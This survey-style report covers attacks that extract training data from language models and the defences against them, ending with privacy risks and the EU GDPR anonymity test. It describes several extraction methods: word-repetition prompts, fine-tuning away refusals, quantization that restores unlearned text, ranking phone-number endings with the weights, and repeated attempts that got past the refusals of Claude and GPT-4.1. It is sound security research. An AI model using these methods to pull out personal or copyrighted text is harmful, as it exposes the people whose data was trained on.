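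Given only two tokens of context, the largest models had a better than 10 per cent chance of producing the next 25 tokens correctly for nearly 30 per cent of the passages after two training passes. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient records could therefore expose them to someone who knew only the patients' names. This attack is grey-box because it requires token probabilities from both models but no gradients. It worked mainly because the models were trained repeatedly on a small dataset.

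For models that had only been through their original training, the true continuation was usually too improbable to appear in 20 attempts. The team instead tested recognition by placing the true continuation among 20 that the model had generated. The membership classifiers ranked it first in 15 and 22 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent by chance. New classifiers, trained to separate true continuations from generated ones, succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. However, the model had written all the wrong answers, so these classifiers may have learned partly to distinguish human writing from the model's. The test also doesn't show that an attacker could get the model to produce the true continuation.

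A newer method changes the weights to help detect whether a document was in the training data. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the beginning of a document and rewards it for continuations that resemble the real one or any of several decoys. The model should learn to reconstruct the document more easily if it has seen it before. The decoys limit how much the extra training itself teaches the model about the real continuation.

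Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a training document above an unseen one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. For books and Llama 2 7B, the method that changes the weights scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent for the best method that left them unchanged. For Wikipedia articles and Qwen2 7B, the scores were 60.6 and 54.3 per cent. The Wikipedia test was designed to reduce differences in date between the training and unseen articles. In the book test, the unseen texts were newer, so changes in style or subject could have raised every method's score. The improvement still suggests that the weights contain evidence of membership that doesn't appear in ordinary outputs, but the attacker must already have the document.

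### Prompts found with gradients

Gradients can also guide a search for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen text. The search estimates which changes to the prompt would make that text more probable, tries some of them and keeps the best. Schwarzschild and colleagues' short-prompt test relies on this kind of search.

The search is flawed because it can put information about the target into the prompt. This may be why Cooper and colleagues found a short enough prompt for Jalen Brunson's remark, which the model had never seen, as well as for the Gretzky line. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' own leading example, the prompt for "To be or not to be" contained the words "to be" and "quote".

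Comparing the prompt's length with the output's in tokens doesn't correct for this. A prompt of 22 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 330 bits of information. If a model gives each token of an ordinary 23-token sentence a probability of 10 per cent, specifying that sentence takes about 76 bits. A prompt shorter than the sentence can therefore contain more than enough information to specify it, even if the model has never seen it.

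Cooper and colleagues also found a fault in the released software. In 11 of their 16 runs, it reported success with a prompt that did not reproduce the target when the model generated text. They don't know whether this affected the published results. For the Gretzky and Brunson tests, they instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token, which guarantees at least about a 17 per cent chance of producing the Gretzky quotation and 9 per cent for the Brunson quotation.

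Schwarzschild and colleagues tested random strings and recent news sentences as controls, but only on Pythia models, and ran no controls on the models used for their main results. The search is also of little use for discovering private text, because it needs the target text as input.

### Working backwards from the weights

Some researchers have tried to infer a model's fine-tuning data without having any of it, by comparing the model's weights with those of its base model. The difference shows the overall direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) search a large public collection for passages that would move the base model's weights in the same direction.

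They first tested this on a GPT-2 model that sorts news stories by topic. A new model trained on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages, labelled by the original model, reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for randomly selected passages and 88 per cent for the real data. For a Llama 3.2 3B model fine-tuned on web documents, the selected text reduced perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 obtained with the real data.

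But the selected text for the Llama model was hardly more like the real data than random text was. Both shared about 85 per cent of the real data's vocabulary, and their measured distance from it in meaning was 1.329 for the selected text and 1.331 for the random text. The method found substitute text with a similar effect on training. This is useful to someone who wants to copy a model's abilities, but it reveals little about the original documents. Researchers have reconstructed training images from some vision models by gradually adjusting the pixels. Text is harder to reconstruct because it consists of separate tokens, which a program can't adjust by small amounts.

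Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, try to infer only the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data. They blend the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 steps to imitate the missing stages of training, then measure how strongly examples of each kind would move the model towards its final weights. The average error was 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. Both models are small and old, and the method requires labelled examples of every category.

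### Memorized but out of reach

The comparison for *The Da Vinci Code* showed that a model can memorize text that nobody could realistically sample from it. Cooper and colleagues ran the same comparison on three more books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, using a later book by the same author to set each threshold. They first removed quotations from older works, such as "The Raven", which *Sunrise on the Reaping* quotes repeatedly.

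| Book in the training data | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Not given |

A probability of 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage can be evidence of memorization, because it corresponds to an average of about 29 per cent per token. If a model gave each token of an unfamiliar novel 10 per cent, a 50-token passage would have a much lower probability, 10⁻⁵⁰. In this comparison, no new passage in the later book had a probability above 10⁻²⁷.

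The thresholds are less rigorous than the conformal test used for Wikipedia. Each depends on a single later book, and the researchers can't give a false-positive rate for it. Passages just above the threshold are the weakest evidence, but most of the memorized text still passes a threshold 100,000 times higher.

Sampling a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ would take about a million times as many attempts as sampling the least probable memorized passage in *The Da Vinci Code*, which would itself take far too many attempts to be practical.

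These probabilities depend on the prompt, so a passage that can't feasibly be extracted with one prefix may be easy to extract with another. In the earlier book study, the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce with a probability of at least 0.1 per cent rose from about 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers supplied 800 tokens of the preceding text instead of 50. An attacker who doesn't have that text can't do this directly, though another prompt might have a similar effect.

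### Better measurement or greater leakage?

For *The Da Vinci Code*, most of the advantage of having the weights is better measurement. Beam search reproduced 10.4 per cent of the book exactly, while 100,000 samples would probably reproduce 12.3 per cent. Only 1.8 per cent of the book was text that beam search recovered and the samples probably would not.

Even the 10.4 per cent figure overstates what someone who doesn't already have the text could learn, because it counts a passage as recovered if the true text is anywhere among 800 candidates. If the attacker kept only the most probable candidate for each passage, the figure would be 6.1 per cent. Beam search still makes extraction take much less computation, since it needs only about as much as generating 20 samples.

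Access to the weights can increase leakage more by removing obstacles to extraction. For example, someone who downloads Llama 2's base model avoids the chat training that suppresses memorized text. But attackers without the weights can avoid some of these obstacles through prompts or fine-tuning. Researchers extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its weights.

Exact probabilities can expose private information when the unknown part is short. Suppose an attacker knows all but the last four digits of someone's telephone number. There are only 10,000 possible endings, and with the weights the attacker can calculate the probability of each and rank them. If the model has memorized the number, the correct ending may rank first even if the model would rarely write it. The attacker can't do the same for an unknown 50-token paragraph, because there are too many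 possible wordings to check.

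## Defences, and the kinds of access they hold against

Developers can reduce extraction when they prepare the training data, while they train the model, after training, or when they decide how the public can access it. The stage matters because anyone who downloads the weights gets whatever the model learned, so limits on what it learns still apply to them, but filters that run on the provider's servers do not.

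### Cleaning the data

Deduplication removes all but one copy of each repeated document in the training data. This ought to help a great deal, since models memorize repeated text far more readily. Nasr and colleagues could test it because Pythia's developers had trained each model size on both the original Pile and a deduplicated version.

| Model | Share of output memorized | Different 50-token strings | Extrapolated total |
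|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

The models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text slightly more often, and the estimated totals hardly changed, possibly because the same amount of training on a smaller dataset means more passes over each remaining document. Near-duplicates may also have survived deduplication. The table doesn't show which documents leaked, so text that once had hundreds of copies may have become harder to extract while other text became easier. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) notes that a model can still memorize a document that occurs only once.

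Developers can also leave sensitive text out of the training data. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a pair of Swiss models with public weights, describes removing personal information, along with all text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even if an older crawl had collected it legitimately. The team did this before training because anyone who downloads a model can undo safeguards added later. Cleaning the data works equally well against every kind of attacker, but only for the text it catches.

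### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only defence here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one of them lacks a single unit of data, such as one document. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much one unit can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Smaller values give stronger protection but require more noise in training.

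In ordinary training, the program averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. In private training, it computes each example's gradient separately, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. One unusual passage can then have only a small effect, which the noise obscures, while a pattern that occurs in thousands of examples still has an effect larger than the noise.

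Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, in this way from the start and released it in September 2025. *VaultGemma* gives its guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, no single training sequence can make any result more than about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance. If a model trained without a certain sequence would have practically no chance of writing a random-looking passage from it, VaultGemma's chance is at most about one in nine billion. (These probabilities include the randomness of training.)

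The same formula limits membership inference. If a test wrongly flags a sequence 0.5 per cent of the time when it is absent from the training data, it can correctly flag that sequence at most 3.7 per cent of the time when it is present. The gradient-based classifier described earlier correctly flagged 22 per cent of Pythia 1B's training passages at that false-positive rate.

The guarantee of differential privacy holds even against someone with the weights. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reason, post-processing invariance, which means that no later calculation can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the protected data again. An attacker without that data can therefore fine-tune the model, compute gradients or try a million prompts without weakening the guarantee. But a developer who applies differential privacy only during fine-tuning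 protects only the fine-tuning data, and the model may already have memorized private text in its original training.

### What the guarantee leaves out

VaultGemma's guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people or documents. One sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. Because k copies multiply ε by k, seven copies raise the factor from 7.4 to exp(14), or about 1.2 million, which is too large to offer much protection.

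Google acknowledges in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that the model has essentially no knowledge of a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally reproduce a fact that occurs in many. Google recommends protecting all of a user's data as one unit where developers can tell which data belongs to whom. Developers can seldom tell this for text from the web.

In its own test, Google found no memorization in about a million training samples, but it drew them at random, and few of them are likely to have had many copies. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead selected 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in The Pile. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked the next 50.

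| Model | Exact completions, one attempt | Within 10% of the true text, one attempt | Exact completions, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |

Differential privacy appears to have reduced the leakage of repeated text by only about 30 per cent. However, the researchers couldn't confirm that VaultGemma had trained on these passages and didn't test it on unseen ones for comparison, so some completions may have been guesses. At least one probably wasn't, because VaultGemma supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a long random-looking identifier, when given the first half. This leakage doesn't violate the differential privacy guarantee, which becomes very weak for text with many copies.

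The loss in quality is large. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2 per cent, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without privacy protection. GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6.0. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending to a description, VaultGemma scored 39.1 per cent, below GPT-2's 47.9. Google compares VaultGemma's overall ability to that of models trained without privacy protection about five years earlier.

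More recent work suggests that private training also makes models generate more false claims. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on AI topics too recent to be in its original training data. An automatic checker judged 37.7 per cent of the claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. The figure before any fine-tuning was 32.9 per cent, so at ε = 8 the model had learned nothing measurable about these topics. For science topics, which were probably in GPT-J's original training data, the share of correct claims fell less, from 56.1 to 53.5 per cent.

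Researchers have found that private training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones, and that a fact must recur several times before the model learns it. These effects are hard to avoid because the training procedure cannot distinguish a rare public fact from a private detail.

### Skipping tokens during training

A cheaper approach is to leave some tokens out of the training objective. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced the Goldfish loss:

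loss = −(1 ÷ |G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them, so it must guess each skipped token to reproduce a passage.

Suppose a model has perfectly memorized the tokens it was trained on and guesses each skipped token correctly half the time. If training skipped every third token, a 50-token passage contains about 17 gaps, and the model has less than a one in 100,000 chance of reciting it all. If training skipped one token in 50, the same passage contains one gap and the chance is one half. A 500-token passage would contain ten gaps, and the chance would be about one in 1,000. Light skipping should therefore protect long passages much better than short ones.

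The two Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, were trained with 2 per cent of tokens skipped. To test the result, the team had inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, up to 128 times in the training data. They gave the models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and had them generate the next 500. The team scored the output using Rouge-L, which measures how many of the true text's words appear in it in the same order. For the 70B model, the average score under greedy decoding was 0.188 for passages seen 128 times and 0.178 for passages it had never seen. The exact matches were only a few tokens long, so the protection was better than the simple calculation suggests.

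*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that after 128 exposures, an 8B model trained in the ordinary way scored above 0.95 on most test passages, while models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did no worse on standard tests. Skipping more tokens reduces memorization further, but *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) reports that it makes the model's predictions worse.

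The method fails when a text circulates in slightly different versions. It chooses which tokens to skip based on the preceding 50 tokens, so that it skips the same ones each time a passage recurs. A different line break can change the choice, and the model can then learn the skipped tokens from another copy. Of the 10,672 Gutenberg passages *Apertus* tested, 22 had scores of at least 0.7, and all came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appear all over the web. News articles that many sites copy with small edits could have the same problem.

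An attacker can't switch this defence off, because it affected what the model learned. But it offers no formal guarantee, and these results come from prompting. Fine-tuning or a search using exact probabilities would be a harder test.

### Refusals and unlearning

After training, a developer can teach the model to decline requests for memorized text. These refusals can take some effort to overcome. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to continue the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and 5,179 to get GPT-4.1 to do so. However, refusal training leaves much of the memorized text in the weights, and fine-tuning can make the model output it again.

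Unlearning is meant to remove particular text from a trained model. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch without that text, which takes a great deal of compute for a large model. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights, for example by training the model to make the unwanted text less probable. They need much less compute, but researchers have repeatedly recovered content that was supposed to have been removed.

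An attacker can sometimes recover unlearned material with only text access. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled k answers to each question about the removed material, scored how much each revealed, and took the highest score. This score rose sharply with k for nearly every existing unlearning method, even though the information had appeared to be gone under greedy decoding. Once sampling produced the first sensitive token, the model often generated the rest with high confidence. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) kept greedy decoding and changed only the prompt, and recovered about twice as much as sampling did.

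Such scores need a comparison with a model that was never trained on the text. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, the fact to be unlearned is that bus route 669 replaced route 666. Three unlearned models gave the right number within 64 samples, but so did a model retrained without the article. With that many attempts, a model can produce a short answer by chance. The team's own method leaked almost nothing in 128 samples on TOFU, a test about invented authors, so sampling doesn't defeat every form of unlearning.

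Someone with the weights can also compress the model, which can restore memorized text that unlearning had suppressed. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and quantization rounds to one decimal place, both become 0.3 and the change disappears. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) explains the effect this way. The attack needs no special prompts or further training, and a user might carry it out by accident.

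Newer methods resist compression better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports little memorization of the removed news articles and books after compression to four bits per weight. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reduced recovery by training the model so that small changes to the weights matter less. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning* avoids the problem by leaving the weights alone and redirecting the model's internal activity while it runs. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the redirection.

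Further training is another way to recover text. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with common unlearning methods quickly relearned the removed material when fine-tuned on it. A newer method slowed this down, though not as much as retraining from scratch. An attacker who can do this already has the text, so the result shows mainly that traces of it remained. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) is more worrying, because forgotten content returned after fine-tuning on harmless data that didn't include it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found a possible reason in networks that store logical clauses. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses almost exactly reversed the path the weights had taken during erasure.

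### When the old model still exists

Even exact unlearning can fail if the attacker has kept the earlier version. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, combined the token probabilities of the old and new models:

log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new)

With w = 1, the result is the old model's prediction. A larger w exaggerates the changes caused by the deletion, which pushes the prediction towards the deleted text. The team fine-tuned two small models on a collection of text, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the text. They gave the attacker the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often the attacker recovered the rest exactly.

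| Models available to the attacker | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

Attackers with both the old and new models extracted more than twice as much from Phi-1.5 as those with only the old one. With Llama 2, the old model alone was enough to extract most of what an attacker with both could get. These rates come from fine-tuning on small datasets and are probably much higher than the rates for web text in a large model's original training. In these experiments, retraining worked well against attackers who had only the new model.

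### Filters on the output

A provider can check each reply against an index of training text and block copies. Ippolito and colleagues built a version that runs while the model is writing. Before adding a token, the program checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the model has to choose another.

A Bloom filter kept the index small. This is a compact record that never misses a sequence stored in it but occasionally flags one that isn't there. Storing only sequences that occurred more than once reduced the index for the 800-gigabyte Pile to 1.6 gigabytes.

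One filter blocked exact copies, but the models then produced near-copies with a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's code assistant Copilot had a similar filter, which blocked matches of about 150 characters. When a prompt used French variable names, Copilot reproduced a well-known function with the names changed. By one similarity measure, up to twice as many outputs counted as approximate copies as counted as exact copies.

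That work dates from 2022, but near-copies are still a problem for filters. Cooper and colleagues report that Llama 1 13B, given a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, has a 14.3 per cent chance of writing the next 50 tokens exactly. Two near-copies have chances of 14.8 and 6.7 per cent, so a filter that blocked only the exact version would leave at least a 21 per cent chance of a recognizable copy. For some passages, the chance of a near-copy is over 85 per cent even though the chance of an exact copy is zero. A provider can make the filter stricter, but it will then block more quotations and ordinary phrases.

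Unlike refusals, filters can keep working after fine-tuning, as OpenAI's did with gpt-3.5-turbo, because they are separate software that customers don't change when they fine-tune the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* likewise attributes some of fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower scores to output filters.

### Limits on access

Withholding token probabilities blocks attacks that need them, such as comparing a model before and after unlearning. It doesn't prevent extraction that uses only the model's text output, and Ahmed and colleagues extracted the books in their study without probabilities.

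Rate limits slow attacks. If a passage has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing on each attempt, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, which would take a month at 100 requests a day. The 480 requests of the Claude run would take only five days under the same limit, and an attacker with several accounts could go faster. A much lower limit would get in the way of ordinary customers.

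Providers can inspect the examples that customers upload for fine-tuning, but the experiment with Virginia Woolf's novels showed that fine-tuning on harmless examples can also make a model output copyrighted text. Testing the fine-tuned model for memorized passages before the customer can use it would be a more direct check. The provider could also keep the output filter on.

### After the weights are released

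A person who downloads a model runs it on their own computer, without the provider's filters, rate limits and account checks, which are separate programs. Refusal training does come with the weights, but the user can train it away or, if the developer has also released the base model, use that instead. The Apertus team accepted this and left resistance to such attacks to whoever deploys the models.

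Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. The developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but can't delete the copies other people have saved or make them install the correction. Users often keep old versions for legitimate reasons, such as fine-tuning. When researchers find a new attack, a company that runs its own model can change it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did by filtering repeated words. The developer of a model with public weights can't do this, so it has to rely on the defences it applied before release.

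### Why weak defences are still worthwhile

Most chatbot users aren't trying to extract training data. The main risk for them is that the model copies a passage without their noticing. Defences that a determined attacker can defeat still work well against this. For example, chat training kept nearly all memorized text out of ChatGPT's replies to random snippets of text.

These defences also make deliberate extraction slower and more expensive. The expense deters someone who wants free books, but not a litigant or a criminal looking for valuable personal data. The effort may also matter in court, since Ahmed and colleagues note that judges are considering whether a simple request produces copyrighted text or someone must first defeat the safeguards.

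The table compares the defences by the access an attacker has.

| Defence | Text only | Fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Partial | Partial | Partial | Little effect on the total extracted from Pythia |
| Differential privacy | Holds for each protected unit | Holds | Holds | Text repeated across many units; less capable models |
| Skipping tokens | Strong in tests | No guarantee | No guarantee | Texts that exist in slightly different versions |
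| Refusal training | Stops most accidental copying | Fails | Fails | Leaves memorized text in the weights |
| Approximate unlearning | Sampling or new prompts may recover text | Further training may recover text | Compression or further training may recover text | Results vary greatly by method |
| Retraining without the text | Holds | Holds | Holds unless the attacker kept the old model | Very high cost |
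| Output filter | Stops exact copies | Holds if the provider keeps it on | Absent | Near-copies |
| Withholding token probabilities | Stops only attacks that need them | Same | Absent | Text alone is often enough |
| Rate limits | Slow the attack | Slow the attack | Absent | Patience or several accounts |
| Checking fine-tuning examples | Does not apply | Partial | Absent | Harmless examples can also release text |

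## The privacy risk for people whose data is in a deployed model

Much of the text extracted from language models is impersonal, such as software licences and website boilerplate, but some is about real people. In a 2023 attack, Nasr and colleagues had ChatGPT repeat the word "poem", and one reply went on to include a person's email signature and contact details.

### Personal information in ChatGPT's output

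To find out how common this was, the team labelled 15,000 outputs. They used search patterns to find telephone and fax numbers, email addresses and postal addresses, and prompted a language model to find other sensitive text. The model caught names, birthdays, web addresses and social media handles, as well as details the patterns could miss, such as an email address with "AT" and "DOT" spelled out. The team then searched the auxiliary dataset for each item to separate real details from invented ones.

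About a fifth of the outputs contained what looked like personal information. The search confirmed that it was real in 85.8 per cent of those, which is 16.9 per cent of all the outputs, or roughly 2,500.

This percentage includes home addresses, but also web addresses, which may not identify anyone. The paper mentions only dozens of affected people, so many of the 2,500 outputs probably repeated the same details or contained only minor ones.

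Some matches may be coincidences, because a common name or a birthday is likely to occur somewhere in nine terabytes of text. The check could also miss real information, because the auxiliary dataset contains only public text. If ChatGPT had revealed a private message, the team would have counted it as invented. The experiment therefore can't show whether ChatGPT leaked anything that had never been public.

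The later tests of fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo and of Gemini found little or no personal information, but they aren't directly comparable with this one. The gpt-3.5-turbo count excluded names and several other kinds of detail, and Google prompted its models with random training documents instead of attacking them.

### Was the information already public?

The team counted a detail only if it appeared in public text, so for much of the output it is fair to say that ChatGPT revealed nothing new. A company's published telephone number is easier to find with a search engine, and a spammer can collect email addresses directly from web pages.

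However, a match shows only that the text was public when someone compiled the dataset. Deleting a page later doesn't remove copies from existing training sets or change the weights of models already trained on them. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 could reproduce some text that had since disappeared from the pages it came from. Their examples were unimportant, such as error logs from a badly configured server, but a home address could survive in the same way. A developer can leave a deleted page out of its next model's training data, but only if it checks whether the pages in its old copies of the web are still online.

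Personal information can also do more harm outside the setting where it was shared. People put contact details in an email signature for the people they write to, and may not realize that a mailing list publishes its archive. A chatbot may give the same details to a stranger who asked about something else.

Chatbots can also mix real details with false ones. ChatGPT sometimes joined text from two sources, and it often surrounded copied passages with invented text. A chatbot that puts one person's real telephone number next to another person's name could cause trouble for both. The 2023 labelling might not have caught such a mismatch, because the team looked up the individual items, not whether they belonged together.

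The objection doesn't apply to private training data, such as medical records or customers' messages. Nasr and colleagues presume that companies keep their training sets secret partly to hide private, user-specific or licensed text.

### Collecting strangers' details and finding one person's

An attacker who collects personal details in bulk can use whatever the model produces. Finding a specific person's record is much harder, especially with an attack that gives no control over the output.

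Suppose a chatbot has memorized the contact details of 10,000 people, and each person's details have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given reply. After 10,000 requests, an attacker can expect to have seen about 100 people's details, but has only a 1 per cent chance of having seen those of one particular person. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about three million requests.

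The experiments on GPT-2 and ChatGPT are strong evidence that bulk collection works. The harm to any one person is harder to judge because it depends on which details come out and who collects them.

A targeted attack is practical only if the attacker has a prompt that makes the record much more probable. The word-repetition attack didn't do this. However, the fine-tuning attack on ChatGPT and the book extraction by Ahmed and colleagues show that an attacker who knows the opening of a heavily memorized text can sometimes get the rest.

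A private person's record is usually harder to extract than a famous novel because the training data contains far fewer copies of it. An attacker also may not know the text that comes before the detail they want, but they can sometimes guess it because many records follow a standard form. For example, if a directory lists each person's name, employer and telephone number in that order, an attacker who knows the name and employer can closely approximate the text before the number.

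### Why repeated text leaks more than a single secret

Each time a passage occurs in training, the training program adjusts the weights to make the model slightly more likely to produce that passage. Later training on other text can undo a single adjustment, but the adjustments build up if the passage occurs a hundred times.

A moderate increase in the probability of each token can make a whole secret much easier to extract. For example, if each digit of a ten-digit telephone number is a separate token, a model that picks digits at random has a one in ten billion chance of writing the number correctly. If repetition raises the probability of each correct digit to 0.5, the chance is about one in 1,000, and at 0.9 it is about 35 per cent. The tests of Comma and OLMo 3 described earlier show the same pattern.

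A secret that occurs once in the training data is therefore fairly safe, but not completely. At OLMo 3's extraction rate of 0.2 per cent for passages that occurred once, an attacker could extract about 2,000 of a million such passages if they had the text that preceded each one in the training data. Many of those 2,000 would probably be easier to predict than a random password, so the rate for passwords should be lower.

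People can't easily tell how often their information occurs in a training set. Other websites may have copied a page, or the developer may have trained on the same text several times. A string can also recur within one document. Carlini and colleagues extracted an 87-character string from GPT-2 that occurred ten times in the training data, all in a single document. A telephone number in an email signature recurs in every message its owner sends, and removing duplicate messages wouldn't remove the repeated number, because the messages differ.

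### A public chatbot

Accidental copying seems rare in ordinary use of a public chatbot. The best figures come from a lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, and they concern news articles, not personal details. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in 20 million conversation logs, or about one in 830,000. The publishers' experts reported similar or lower rates, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

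Deliberate attempts recovered more. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on models the public can't use, and obtained partial copies of just under 2.6 per cent of the articles at issue. Personal details could leak at a different rate from news text, and a search for copied sentences would miss something as short as a telephone number.

A chatbot may also expose what its own users have typed, if the provider trains on their conversations. Most secrets in a conversation probably occur only once, which makes them hard to extract. But some users paste the same material into every conversation, such as a company's internal instructions or a block of code that contains a password. This material is then repeated in the training data, which makes it easier to extract.

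Outside researchers would struggle to measure leakage of private conversations, because the usual check requires a copy of the training text, which isn't public. The provider has both the conversations and the model, so it can run the check. Otherwise, a leak will be noticed only if someone recognizes their own words in a chatbot's reply.

### A company model trained on its own records

The risk of targeted extraction is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records. The dataset is small, the company may train on it several times, and people who use the model often know whose record they want.

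In Wang and colleagues' experiment with Llama 7B, exact recovery was about 100 times as likely after three passes through the fine-tuning data as after one. Llama 7B is older and much smaller than the current leading models, so the figure may not apply to a company's system.

Insiders can also attack such a model. For example, a personnel department might fine-tune an assistant on staff files and then let the whole company use it. The company can control which employees may open each file in a database, but a model trained on those files can't reliably enforce the same permissions. An employee who types a colleague's name and the usual heading of a disciplinary report may get part of the actual report.

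The company can reduce this risk by training for fewer passes over the data, by removing names and numbers first, or by using differential privacy. It can also keep the records out of training altogether and have the software fetch them when a user asks a question. Rijo points out that text fetched this way can look identical to memorized text in the output. But with retrieval, the software can check the user's permissions before it fetches a file, and the company can delete the file later. The software may still leak data by fetching the wrong file, but this approach avoids storing personal details in weights that are difficult to correct.

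### A released open-weight model

People whose data is in an open-weight model depend almost entirely on what the developer did before release for their privacy, because the provider's filters and usage limits don't come with the weights. They are most exposed to someone who already knows most of a secret, such as all but the last few digits of a telephone number, and can use the weights to rank the possible endings.

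A person who discovers their details in an open-weight model has little chance of getting them removed from every copy, and anyone who keeps a copy can try new attacks on it for years. But outside researchers can also examine the model thoroughly, which may reveal problems that would stay hidden in a closed one. This helps most if the developer has also published the training data or described its sources.

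### When EU law treats a model as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't cover anonymous information, so developers have a strong interest in whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

Ireland's data protection authority put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body that promotes consistent application of the GDPR, in September 2024. The board answered in December. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and national authorities have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if both of the following are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used to train it:

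1. the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
2. the likelihood that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

When authorities assess whether a model is anonymous, they must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else to identify people. Relevant factors include the cost and time an attack would take, the available technology, and any other information that could help identify someone. A model whose purpose is to provide personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

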